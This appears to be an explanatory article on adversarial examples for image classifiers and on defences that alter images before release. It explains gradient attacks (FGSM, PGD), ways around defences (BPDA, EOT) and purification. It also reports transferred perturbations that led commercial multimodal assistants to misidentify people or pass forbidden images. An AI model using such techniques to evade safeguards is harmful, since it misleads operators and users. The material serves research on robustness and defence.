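# Perturbing images in advance so that adversarial examples cannot be made from them

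## Adversarial examples and the defences that act after them

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, within a small limit, so that a neural network misclassifies it. A person comparing it with the original usually sees no difference. Researchers have studied the problem since 2013, and most of the defences they have proposed are post-hoc, meaning that they act on the network or the incoming image to stop adversarial examples from succeeding. With a pre-defence, the user alters the original image before releasing it, so that an attacker who starts from it fails to produce an adversarial example. Both kinds of defence depend on how an attacker computes the alteration.

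### How an attacker follows the gradient

An image classifier takes the colour values of an image and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "lorry". Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Each class therefore occupies a region in the space of all possible images, and the decision boundary is the surface where one region meets another. An attacker wants to move an image across that boundary without visibly changing it.

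An attacker decides how to change an image by using the network's loss, a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct class. The usual choice of loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.01 when the network gives the correct class 99% and 4.6 when it gives it 1%. Engineers train a network by adjusting its weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. Both use the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each adjustable number increases. For the attacker, the adjustable numbers are the image's colour values. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 of these values (32 by 32 pixels, three colour channels).

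The attacker's budget ε is the maximum distance allowed between the original image x_o and the attacked image x_a. Under the L-infinity norm, that distance is the largest change to any single colour value. Under the L2 norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image files usually store a colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. This is the usual budget for CIFAR-10; for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 4/255 is common. The usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which lets the attacker change every value by a little more than two steps, or change a single value by half its range and leave the rest alone.

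The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

x_a = x_o + ε · sign(∇L(x_o, y))

Here y is the correct class, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. Every colour value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. For a small change r, the loss rises by roughly the sum, over all colour values, of the change times the gradient entry. If the norm limits each entry of r to at most ε in absolute value, that sum is largest when r = ε · sign(∇L), and it then equals ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Thousands of tiny contributions can therefore add up to a large rise in the loss, even when the change to the image is invisible. Under an L2 budget, the best single step follows the gradient.

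This estimate treats the loss as a straight slope, which holds only close to the starting image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

x^(t+1) = Π( x^(t) + α · sign(∇L(x^(t), y)) )

The step size is α. If a step takes the image outside the budget, the projection Π moves it to the nearest point within the budget. For L-infinity, this means clipping each colour value to within ε of its original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated points with a far higher loss.

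PGD rarely fails against an undefended network. *Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50 steps of PGD at a budget of only 3/255 reduced the classification accuracy of DINOv2, a widely used vision model, from 94.89% to zero.

### Three families of attack

*Immune Defense* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) groups attacks by how the attacker obtains the perturbation. It describes gradient-based attacks, such as FGSM and PGD, as fast and good at transferring to other networks, but limited in strength.

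Optimisation-based attacks drop the fixed budget and search for a perturbation that is both small and effective. The best-known example, due to Carlini and Wagner, minimises

‖r‖ + λ · g(x_o + r)

where g falls to zero or below exactly when the network outputs the class the attacker has chosen. Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021), in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, give this form and note that the attacker finds the weight λ by binary search. The resulting images look clean and fool the network reliably, but the search is slow and the perturbations tend to fit one network too closely to work on others. The line between these two families is not sharp, since PGD is also an optimisation method, and Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of the field, treat them as one.

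In generation-based attacks, the attacker first trains a second neural network to produce adversarial images. In AdvGAN, this network is a generator that learns to fool both the target classifier and a discriminator, a network that tries to tell the generator's output from real images. Training takes a lot of computation, but the attacker does it only once. After that, a single pass through the generator turns any new image into an adversarial one, and the attacker no longer needs the target classifier. A related design, the Universal Adversarial Network, converts random noise into one perturbation that an attacker can add to any image in a dataset.

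Attacks in every family can be untargeted, where the attacker accepts any wrong class, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular one. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies.

### Transfer and the standard test

PGD needs the network's gradients, so in its plain form it is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the architecture and the weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the outputs. "Grey-box" covers cases in between, and its meaning varies between authors. For Guo and colleagues, it can mean that the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Kherchouche and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows everything about the model but nothing about the defence.

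Attackers often do not need access to the target model because perturbations transfer between models. They run PGD on a surrogate model they control and send the result to the target. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) used plain PGD against a group of public CLIP models, which link images to text. The perturbed images misled commercial systems including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, though the attackers knew nothing about their weights or architecture. In hundreds of attempts to make six such models misidentify a person or pass forbidden images, success rates ran from 22% to 100%. Perturbations that make a model misrecognise an image transfer consistently, but images meant to break a model's safety rules transfer unreliably.

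A defence that stops one badly tuned attack can look better than it is. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which was built to remove the tuning. It runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD with different losses; FAB, which looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary; and Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs and no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the literature, Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models this way and often found their robustness overstated by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack is now the usual way to measure robust accuracy, the share of images a model still classifies correctly under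 attack.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has stood up best changes the network. In adversarial training, engineers attack each training image and teach the network the correct class for the attacked version. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a problem with two levels:

min over θ of the average of [ max over x_a within ε of x_o of L(θ, x_a, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which they approximated with PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights θ. Their 2017 model kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks.

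*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports on 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. The newest entries date from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of attacked ones correctly. The averages for all 98 models in that category are 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% on attacked ones.

Those clean accuracies are below the 99.5% that the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model reaches. On ImageNet, where Bunzel could compare every robust model with an ordinary one of the same architecture, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 points on average. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) projects that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% as computing increases, and that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations. The test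 itself accounts for part of the remaining gap. In a small study with human viewers, about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fitted their original label.

Training against L-infinity attacks gives only limited protection against attacks under other norms. The method also requires retraining the model, which Belousov and colleagues regard as prohibitive for large, frozen vision models shared by many applications.

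### Transforming or purifying the incoming image

Another approach, which takes less computation, leaves the network unchanged and processes each incoming image to try to remove the perturbation while keeping the content. JPEG compression, blurring and reducing the number of colours are all such input transformations. *ComDefend* (Jia, Wei and colleagues, 2018) trained a network to do this, using only clean images so that its output would resemble a clean image. One half of the network compresses each 24-bit pixel to 12 bits, and the other half reconstructs the image.

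How well this works depends heavily on the attack. Belousov and colleagues tested DINOv2 with perturbations limited to 3/255. Under PGD, JPEG compression raised its accuracy from zero to 52.69%. With the same compression, accuracy was only 2.75% under a stronger attack, which averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image so that the perturbation survives processing. Blurring gave 88.60% under PGD and 69.72% under the stronger attack, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about four points. Their own method reduces each colour channel to a few levels, spreads the rounding errors to neighbouring pixels and then blurs the image. Its accuracy under the stronger attack was 79.55%. They report that it also resisted an attacker who knew about it, but the perturbation limit was well under half of the 8/255 customary on CIFAR-10.

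Defences are usually much less effective against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) describes one such attack on an AI agent that reads web-shop pages. Once the attacker knew which transformation the agent applied, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% for JPEG compression and from 39.6% to 12.1% for added random noise.

Purification uses a generative model, which has learned what natural images look like, to replace the incoming image with a plausible clean one. Current versions mostly use diffusion models. The defender adds enough noise to the image to drown out the perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. Adding more noise means a longer diffusion process, which distorts the image and lowers accuracy on clean images, but a shorter process makes it easier for the attacker to compute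 gradients. *DiffAttack* (2023) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10.

Despite their name, purifiers probably do not remove adversarial perturbations. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports tests in which the attacker also knew the random draws, and concludes that the protection comes from randomness, which makes an effective attack direction hard to find, rather than from removing the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers compatible evidence that purifiers mostly smooth a perturbation into some consistent direction and seldom restore the network's original response.

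The measured robustness of purifiers has fallen as attacks improved. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack through a purifier with nine diffusion steps reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1% on 64 images that were initially classified correctly. Some of that loss may be due to chance, since a random purifier occasionally spoils an unattacked image. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two standard diffusion purifiers under DiffBreak, an attack that uses smooth, low-frequency changes. This figure is not comparable with the 75% from adversarial training because DiffBreak does not keep to an ordinary norm budget. The newer purifier that *TARO* proposes performed considerably better.

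Comparable figures are scarce. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that public leaderboards have excluded defences with random or non-differentiable parts because such defences are hard to evaluate.

### Detection

A detector flags an attacked image so that the operator can reject it, rather than trying to classify it correctly. One method, feature squeezing, compares the network's output on the image with its output on a smoothed or colour-reduced copy and flags the image if the two differ by more than a threshold. Kherchouche and colleagues instead measure statistics that are common to natural photographs and that perturbations disturb.

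A detector whose threshold gives a 5% false-positive rate rejects one clean image in twenty, and Kherchouche and colleagues note that many detectors reached high detection rates only by rejecting a significant share of legitimate images. An attacker who knows about the detector can also include it in the attack's objective. In the adaptive test of *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), the attacker raises the classification loss while lowering the detector's score, and succeeds only when the image both fools the classifier and passes the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026) repeats the general finding that adaptive attacks often bypass detectors that had seemed reliable.

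Newer detectors are tested this way. The detector in *Learning to Verify* (2026) beat its competitors on three datasets when each was tested against an attack aimed at its own score. But in a matched comparison under adaptive attack, a variant without the signature the method is named after performed better, so the source of the advantage is unclear.

### Obfuscated gradients

A defender might try to withhold the gradients an attacker needs. Several defences did so around 2018, some by design and some by accident, and appeared to resist PGD. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on withholding gradients. Their new attacks circumvented six of the seven completely and one partly, under the conditions set in each defence's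 own paper.

Gradients can fail in three ways, and attackers can get round each. A defence shatters gradients when it includes an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. The attacker then runs the defence unchanged in the forward pass but substitutes a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). If a preprocessor's output closely resembles its input, the substitute can be the identity function, so the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the processed image and uses it as the gradient for the original.

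Randomised defences make any single gradient misleading, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, which is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Defences that run a long chain of computations can make gradients vanish or explode. The attacker can then use BPDA again, or rewrite the problem in terms of other variables, chosen so that the chain leaves the image unchanged and drops out of the calculation.

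| Defence | Data | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under the new attack | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (colour values become strings of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% | EOT |
| Best of five input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| PixelDefend, an early purifier | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |

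Adversarial training was the main exception. Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscation in it and could not push its accuracy below the claimed level. Combined with thermometer encoding, it had scored 80% in the original evaluation but scored only 30% in theirs, which was worse than adversarial training alone.

They also listed five symptoms of gradient obfuscation, such as one-step attacks outperforming iterative ones, or attacks failing on some images even when the size of the perturbation is unlimited. Other researchers then began to treat the absence of these symptoms as proof of a sound defence. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a defence can pass all five checks and still owe its robustness to obfuscation.

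*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) still presents operations that block gradients from reaching the attacker and counts the resulting rise in white-box accuracy as an improvement. BPDA is less effective against diffusion purifiers than it was against JPEG compression. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that this is because BPDA treats the purifier as leaving the image unchanged, while a diffusion model changes even a clean image too much for that to be a good approximation. Evaluators with enough computing power therefore calculate the full gradient through the purifier and average it over random draws; *NADD* (2026) uses 20.

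*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) points out that, however well a defence hides the gradient, perturbations that fool the network still exist within the budget and are only harder to find. Wang and colleagues describe gradient obfuscation as the only earlier defence that hindered the making of adversarial examples, and they cite its failure as a reason to change the image instead.

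## What it means to prevent an adversarial example from being generated

Wang and colleagues claim that their method prevents attackers from generating adversarial examples, whereas earlier defences stop those examples from succeeding. Whether this is a real difference depends on what counts as a protected image. Two research groups have formally defined the term, and their definitions are not equivalent.

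### The immune example and the robust region

Wang and colleagues call a protected image an immune example. Take an original image x_o with correct class y, a classifier f, and an attack algorithm g, which receives an image and returns an altered one. The image x_p is an immune example of x_o if

f(x_p) = y and f(g(x_p)) = y, with ‖x_p − x_o‖ ≤ δ

The classifier must give the correct class both to the protected image and to the image the attack produces from it. The limit δ keeps the defender's change hard to see. The attacker's budget ε does not appear, because any limit on the attack is a setting inside g. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker and the defender both know the classifier completely.

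In *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, Moon, An and Song (2022) start from everything an attacker could do within a budget, rather than from one algorithm. They define the robust region of a classifier as the set of images whose predicted class no change within ε can alter:

R_ε(f) = { x : f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within ε of x }

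An image in this region can still have the wrong class, provided the classifier gives the same wrong class to everything around it. Moon and colleagues therefore add a condition on the class. They call an original image preemptively robust if there is some x_p within δ of it such that

f(x_p) = y and x_p ∈ R_ε(f)

Together, the two conditions mean that f correctly classifies every image within ε of x_p. *The Best Defense is a Good Offense* (Frosio and Kautz, 2023) states its goal in this form and calls the search for such an x_p robustification.

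An image that satisfies Moon and colleagues' conditions is also an immune example for every attack that stays within ε of it, because the attack's output is one of the images that f must classify correctly. The reverse does not hold, since even an unaltered image is an immune example for any attack that fails on it.

Wang and colleagues used an optimisation method to protect CIFAR-10 images against AdvGAN, a generator-based attack. The protection stopped AdvGAN on every image where the attack had previously worked, but it stopped AdvGAN++, a modified version, on only 0.7% of the images where that version had worked.

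Moon and colleagues tested protected ImageNet images at ε = 4/255. Their classifier kept 59.66% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD but only 48.24% under AutoAttack. At least 11% of the test images therefore resisted PGD without being in the robust region. AutoAttack does not try every possible change either, so an image that resists it may still be outside the region. Frosio and Kautz instead calculate bounds on the classifier's output.

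All of this assumes that the attacker treats x_p as the original. For an attacker who knows about the alteration, Moon and colleagues use a different standard. Such an attacker tries to make an adversarial example of x_o without having seen it, so the distance counts from x_o rather than from x_p. If a is an attack designed against the defender's method, the defence holds when either

f(a(x_p, y)) = y or ‖a(x_p, y) − x_o‖ > ε

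This standard is again relative to one attack. It also counts a misclassified image as a failed attack if the image lies too far from the original. That is reasonable if the attacker must stay close to the original, but less convincing if the attacker only wants a website to misclassify an image that looks normal, because people who see the image online have no original to compare it with.

The two groups also use "white-box" differently. For Moon and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the classifier and the defence, while a grey-box attacker knows only the classifier. Wang and colleagues call an immune defence white-box when the defender knows the attack.

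### A worked example on a number line

Suppose an image is a single number, and the classifier assigns positive numbers to class A and negative numbers to class B, so the decision boundary is at 0. The original image is 3, and the attacker and the defender can each move an image by up to 4.

The attacker can move the original to −1, which is in class B. If the defender releases 7 instead, the attacker can reach only the numbers from 3 to 11. These are all in class A, so 7 is in the robust region. On this side of the boundary, that region is all numbers above 4, so a number just above 4 would also have worked.

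More generally, a defender must move an image at distance d from a single straight boundary directly away from it by more than ε − d. A defender whose budget equals the attacker's can therefore protect any image that starts on the correct side, however close it is to the boundary. Moon and colleagues gave the attacker and defender equal budgets in all their experiments.

Releasing 7 does not change the classifier, which still assigns the point −1 to class B. That point is still within 4 of the original, so it remains an adversarial example of the original. An attacker who starts at 7 cannot reach −1 because it is 8 away, but anyone who has a copy of the original, or can recover it from the protected image, can still produce −1.

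In a real network, a class usually has other classes on many sides. Suppose class A occupies only the numbers from 0 to 6. Every point in it is within 3 of a boundary, so an attacker with a budget of 4 can push any point out of the class. The robust region then contains no points in class A, so no choice of δ can satisfy Moon and colleagues' definition.

An immune example can still exist for a particular attack. An attack that always subtracts 4 turns the original at 3 into −1, which is misclassified. If the defender moves the image to 5, the same attack produces 1, which is in class A, so 5 is immune to it. An attacker who adds 4 instead reaches 9 and succeeds.

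Papers seem to disagree over which networks a pre-defence can help. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) lists as a limitation that such defences do not work for non-robust models. Moon and colleagues tested only classifiers already trained to resist attacks or random noise, and Frosio and Kautz likewise assume a classifier with certified training. But Wang and colleagues report almost complete protection against AdvGAN on a CIFAR-10 classifier for which they describe no robust training. These findings may be consistent, because images could still be protected against one known attack even if the network has few or no robust points near them.

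### Generation and success

Under either definition, an attack on a protected image runs as usual and returns an altered image. Wang and colleagues call this output an adversarial example even when the classifier gives it the correct class. So in their notation, the attack does generate an adversarial example from an immune example, but it fails to fool the classifier.

Moon and colleagues follow the usual definition, in which an adversarial example must be misclassified as well as within the budget. Under this definition, the attack generates no adversarial examples from a protected image, but this is only another way of saying that the attack failed.

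A perfectly robust classifier would also prevent adversarial examples, without anyone altering the images, because it would assign the correct class to every image within ε of every natural image. Moon and colleagues report a partial case. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier kept 51.68% accuracy on unaltered images under AutoAttack at 8/255, so AutoAttack found no adversarial example for about half of them. When Moon and colleagues altered the images and kept the same classifier, accuracy rose to 81.70%.

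Moon and colleagues also solve a problem of the same form as adversarial training:

min over x_p within δ of x_o of [ max over x_a within ε of x_p of L(θ, x_a, y) ]

Only the outer variable has changed, from the network's weights to the image.

Preventing the generation of adversarial examples can also refer to defences that act on the model rather than the original image. In *A Data-driven Adversarial Examples Recognition Framework via Adversarial Feature Genomes*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) describe gradient masking as an attempt to prevent adversarial examples from being generated, and adversarial training as making them harder to generate.

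The difference between generating an adversarial example and succeeding with it is clearer when a system uses a detector. If the detector rejects an image that fools the classifier, the adversarial example still exists, and the attacker can send it to another system that has no detector. An image that a purifier would have cleaned poses the same risk to a system without a purifier.

Wang and colleagues argue that stopping attacks at one model leaves other, non-robust networks exposed. Their definition, however, refers to a single classifier f. Even if an attack on f fails, the same image might still yield an adversarial example for another network. A claim to protect other networks therefore needs evidence that the protection transfers to them, which the definition does not require.

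### Who acts, when, and on what

The more useful distinction is who makes the change, when, and to what. Frosio and Kautz sort defences into those that make the network robust, those that respond after the attack and those that act before it. *Fast Preemptive Robustification* (Liang and Pun, 2026) classifies defences by stage, as training-time, pre-attack and post-attack. Its pre-attack stage comes after the model is deployed but before it receives the image, while the image is in storage or in transit. Wang, Chang and colleagues compare the same three groups, and the last column of the table gives the main drawbacks they list.

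| Stage | Who acts | What they change | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-time | The model's developer | The network's weights or design | Usually lowers accuracy on clean images; requires replacing the model in use |
| Pre-attack | The image's owner, or the device that captures it | The original image, before release | Protects only images that someone has processed; does not work for non-robust models |
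| Post-attack | The operator of the system | The incoming image, or the decision to accept it | Lowers accuracy on clean images; adds computation at test time |

This chronological order does not match Wang and colleagues' division into pre-defences and post-defences. They count adversarial training as a post-defence, although the developer has usually finished it before the attacker chooses an image. Frosio and Kautz justify such a grouping by arguing that a robust classifier takes effect only once the attacked image arrives. Their argument fits the protected image less well, because its protection also depends on how the classifier responds after the attack.

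Acting on the image lets the defender handle one image at a time. Liang and Pun describe this as moving the burden from the model to the sample. Adversarial training has to find one set of weights that works for all images. According to Moon and colleagues, it pushes the training images away from the decision boundary, which lowers accuracy on clean images. A pre-defence needs only one suitable point near each image. But it can't protect a photograph that its owner released without the defence, or one that the attacker took.

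Frosio and Kautz argue that whoever moves first has a significant advantage. Moving first also has a disadvantage, because the attacker chooses x_a after seeing x_p, as the formula above shows, and the defender cannot then revise the image. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of perturbations that owners add to their images to stop unwanted uses, likewise finds that claims of protection fail most often when the other side knows about the perturbation and adapts to it. Any advantage the defender has in a pre-defence probably comes from withholding the original rather than from moving first.

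The main pre-defences already combine the stages. One version of Frosio and Kautz's method trains the classifier together with the network that alters the images. Moon and colleagues devised a training scheme that allows original images to lie near the boundary, as long as there are robust points nearby. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this training raised clean accuracy from 86.72% to 88.54%, and accuracy on protected images under AutoAttack from 81.70% to 82.88%.

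Liang and Pun tested a pre-defence on models that others had adversarially trained. Their method, which sharpens the image, reduced the attack success rate from 12.1% to 10.3%. The attacks were generated on surrogate models, so the figures do not apply to an attacker with full access to the target.

### Perturbations meant to make a model fail

Many owners alter their images before release for the opposite purpose, to make a model fail. Privacy tools such as Fawkes and LowKey perturb a photograph of a face so that recognition systems cannot identify the person. *Disrupting Deepfakes* (2020) uses perturbations to interfere with networks that manipulate faces. Researchers have since applied the same approach to general image editors.

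Zhang, Chen and colleagues give a general condition for such methods. Let F be the unwanted system and y the output it is built to obtain, such as a person's name. Let h be any processing that happens after release, such as compression or a deliberate attempt to remove the perturbation. The owner then looks for an x_p that stays close to x_o and satisfies

F(h(x_p)) ≠ y

For a pre-defence, the corresponding condition is f(g(x_p)) = y. The owner of an immune example wants the system to get the answer right, unlike the owner of a cloaked face. A cloaked photograph is itself an adversarial example for the recognition system, made by the person it shows so that the system gets the answer wrong.

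The methods against editing also depend on misleading a model. In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) protect photographs against latent diffusion models, which convert an image into a compact internal representation before editing it. Their simpler method looks for a small perturbation r that minimises

‖E(x_o + r) − z‖²

where E is the part of the model that produces the representation, and z is a representation chosen by the owner, such as that of a plain grey image. The photograph looks unchanged to a person, but the editor works from something close to grey. A costlier version aims at the final output and pushes the whole editing process towards a chosen image. Both use PGD.

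In one test, Salman and colleagues edited a photograph of two men watching tennis so that it would show them at a wedding. With the simpler protection, the edited image looked unrealistic, but the men still wore wedding suits. With the more compute-intensive protection, the suits were gone too. The researchers also made 60 edits and compared those from protected and unprotected photographs using FID, a score that rises as two sets of images become less alike. The FID was 82.57 with only random noise added, 130.6 with the simpler protection and 167.6 with the more compute-intensive one.

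These methods work less well on models the owner cannot inspect. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) notes that images protected against one model often lose their protection against others. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead targets the check that commercial editors run on each uploaded image for forbidden content. It perturbs a harmless photograph so that the check flags it, and the service then refuses to edit the image, whatever the user asks for. The paper reports that this worked more than 88% of the time on each of three commercial systems, from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

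*MIRAGE* shows how directly the two aims conflict. It protects a harmless photograph from editing by causing a safety classifier to misclassify it as forbidden. A successful pre-defence for the same classifier would prevent that misclassification and so leave the photograph open to editing.

Meeting Moon and colleagues' definition is also harder than misleading a fixed model. The defender needs an image whose entire neighbourhood the model gets right, whereas an owner trying to mislead the model needs only one nearby image that it gets wrong. If someone removes the cloak from a face, the recognition system may identify the person at once. A classifier may still read an immune example correctly after its protection is removed, but the attacker again has a starting point from which an attack can succeed.

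Researchers use the language of immunity for more than one of these aims. Salman and colleagues say they "immunize" photographs, and *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* calls the whole line of work image immunization. *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the biological comparison for a post-hoc defence that chooses a denoising method for each incoming face image.

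The meaning of "proactive" varies as much. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use it for owners who perturb images to stop unwanted uses. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, use it for defences applied while training a model, and call defences that act on incoming data reactive. Even "preemptive" is not a reliable label, because Wang, Chang and colleagues apply it to the methods of Moon and colleagues and of Frosio and Kautz, but also list deepfake prevention among its uses.

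Unadversarial examples also aim at correct classification. They are patches or textures that designers add to an object so that a network recognises it more reliably despite noise or distortion. Designers make them by following the classifier's gradient towards the correct class, as can be done for a pre-defence, but don't design them to withstand an attacker who chooses the worst possible change. Moon and colleagues consider this the closest work to their own, and regard protection against worst-case changes as much harder.

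## The threat from freely available images, and whom a pre-defence protects

Wang and colleagues justify altering images with an argument about public photographs. If nobody controls the generation of adversarial examples, they write, the images within anyone's reach are no longer secure and could threaten non-robust networks at any time. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

- Anyone can obtain images that other people have made public.
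- Anyone can turn such an image into an adversarial example.
- Many of the models in use are not robust.
- A post-hoc defence protects only the models whose operators adopt it.

The conclusion is that someone should protect the images at the source. Wang and colleagues state only part of the last premise, that existing defences cannot restrict the generation of adversarial examples and so cannot protect images.

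They describe this generation as "unregulated", which here means without technical control, whether or not a law forbids it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues explain that an owner might want technical control as well as legal rights because lawsuits and regulation respond to misuse after it happens, while the owner can change the image only before releasing it. They cite lawsuits against Stability AI, a maker of image generators, over pictures used for training. Even if the owners win, their published pictures will be as easy to perturb as before.

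### What an attacker needs

The premise that anyone can make an adversarial example is roughly right. Wang and colleagues trained five attack generators against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which succeeded on 85.9% to 98.6% of unprotected images. The attacker had complete knowledge of the classifier, which most people don't have for a commercial system. But in 2026 tests by Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, perturbations computed on public models also misled commercial ones, so an attacker can often do without that knowledge.

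Ordinary training also leaves models as vulnerable to attack as the argument requires, since PGD rarely fails against an undefended network. Wang and colleagues do not count how many deployed models are undefended, but adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, which gives operators a reason to avoid it.

A post-hoc defence helps only those who install it, but a pre-defence has a similar gap. A purifier covers every image sent to one model, including photographs the attacker took. A pre-defence covers only the images it has been applied to, and at most for the models to which its protection extends. An operator can install a purifier alone, whereas cutting off the supply of usable images would take the cooperation of nearly everyone who publishes photographs.

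Neither Wang and colleagues nor Moon and colleagues name an incident in which someone perturbed another person's image to mislead a deployed system. Moon and colleagues support the threat they describe by citing a general reference on interception and two research papers. Researchers ran the tests on commercial systems. This evidence shows that such attacks are feasible, but not how often they happen.

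### Unprotected copies

A pre-defence helps more when the attacker needs a particular image. For example, someone who wants a shop's search engine to misread the picture on a rival's product page has to start from that picture. But an attacker who wants a classifier to mistake a lorry for a bird can use any picture of a lorry, including an unprotected one.

In the second case, even very wide adoption would achieve little. Suppose owners had protected 99 of every 100 lorry photographs online. An attacker who tried 100 of them at random would still have a 63% chance of finding at least one without protection (1 − 0.99^100), and would recognise it when the attack worked. The attacker could also take a new photograph of a lorry instead of using one found online.

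When the attacker does need a particular image, an older, unprotected copy may be available. The owner may have posted the photograph before protecting it, or sent it to friends who posted it. *FoggySight* (2020) addresses this problem in face recognition, where companies had already scraped people's photographs from social media. It proposes that a community of users modify the photographs they post from then on, so that these crowd out the scraped ones when a recogniser looks for a match. This approach does not carry over to adversarial examples, because a recogniser compares a face with many stored photographs, whereas an attacker needs only one starting image. Adding protected images does not make the unprotected one any harder to use.

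*Fawkes* (2020), the face-cloaking tool, measures how quickly leaked uncloaked photographs can undo protection. In this study, a tracker trains a recognition model on photographs of a user, and the cloaks cause the model to learn the wrong features. The tracker may still obtain some uncloaked photographs, because users make mistakes and newspapers and websites publish pictures of them. On FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity faces, the protection success rate fell below 39% once more than 15% of the user's photographs were uncloaked.

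A pre-defence protects each image separately, so a leaked original of one photograph does not weaken the protection of the rest. But an attacker who has the original needs nothing else to attack that photograph. In face recognition, by contrast, an uncloaked photograph weakens the protection of all the others, because the tracker trains on them together.

### An intercepted upload

Moon and colleagues consider a narrower case, in which unprotected copies matter less. A user uploads a photograph to a service that tags it automatically, such as a social network. A man-in-the-middle attacker intercepts the photograph between the user and the service and perturbs it, so that the service gives it the wrong tag. They point out that the attacker could also choose a perturbation to insult the user.

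The defence assumes that the user has the image before the attacker does. Before uploading, the user's software alters the photograph slightly so that attacks on it fail, then discards the original, so the attacker sees only the protected version. This assumption is realistic for a photograph that has never left the phone, but not for one that has been online for years, because an attacker may already have the original.

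The interceptor also has to use whatever image the user sends and cannot pick an easier one. The user would suffer from an insulting tag and is also the person who can prevent it. When the attacker uses public images instead, the owner of a lorry photograph has little reason to care that a stranger used it to fool someone else's classifier.

Moon and colleagues compute the protection using the service's own classifier, which creates a practical difficulty in this scenario. If the service did this on its servers, the photograph would already have crossed the network unprotected. The service would have to include the classifier in its app, where an attacker could extract it. This does not weaken Moon and colleagues' results, because they assume that the attacker knows the classifier anyway, but a company may not want to expose its model. Wang, Chang and colleagues instead compute the protection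 on a surrogate model, so the user needs nothing from the service.

An interceptor who can alter an upload can usually also replace it. Someone who wants to insult the user could substitute an offensive picture, and no pre-defence would prevent that. A pre-defence helps only if the attacker wants the photograph to look unchanged to people while the service misreads it.

### Encryption and signed provenance

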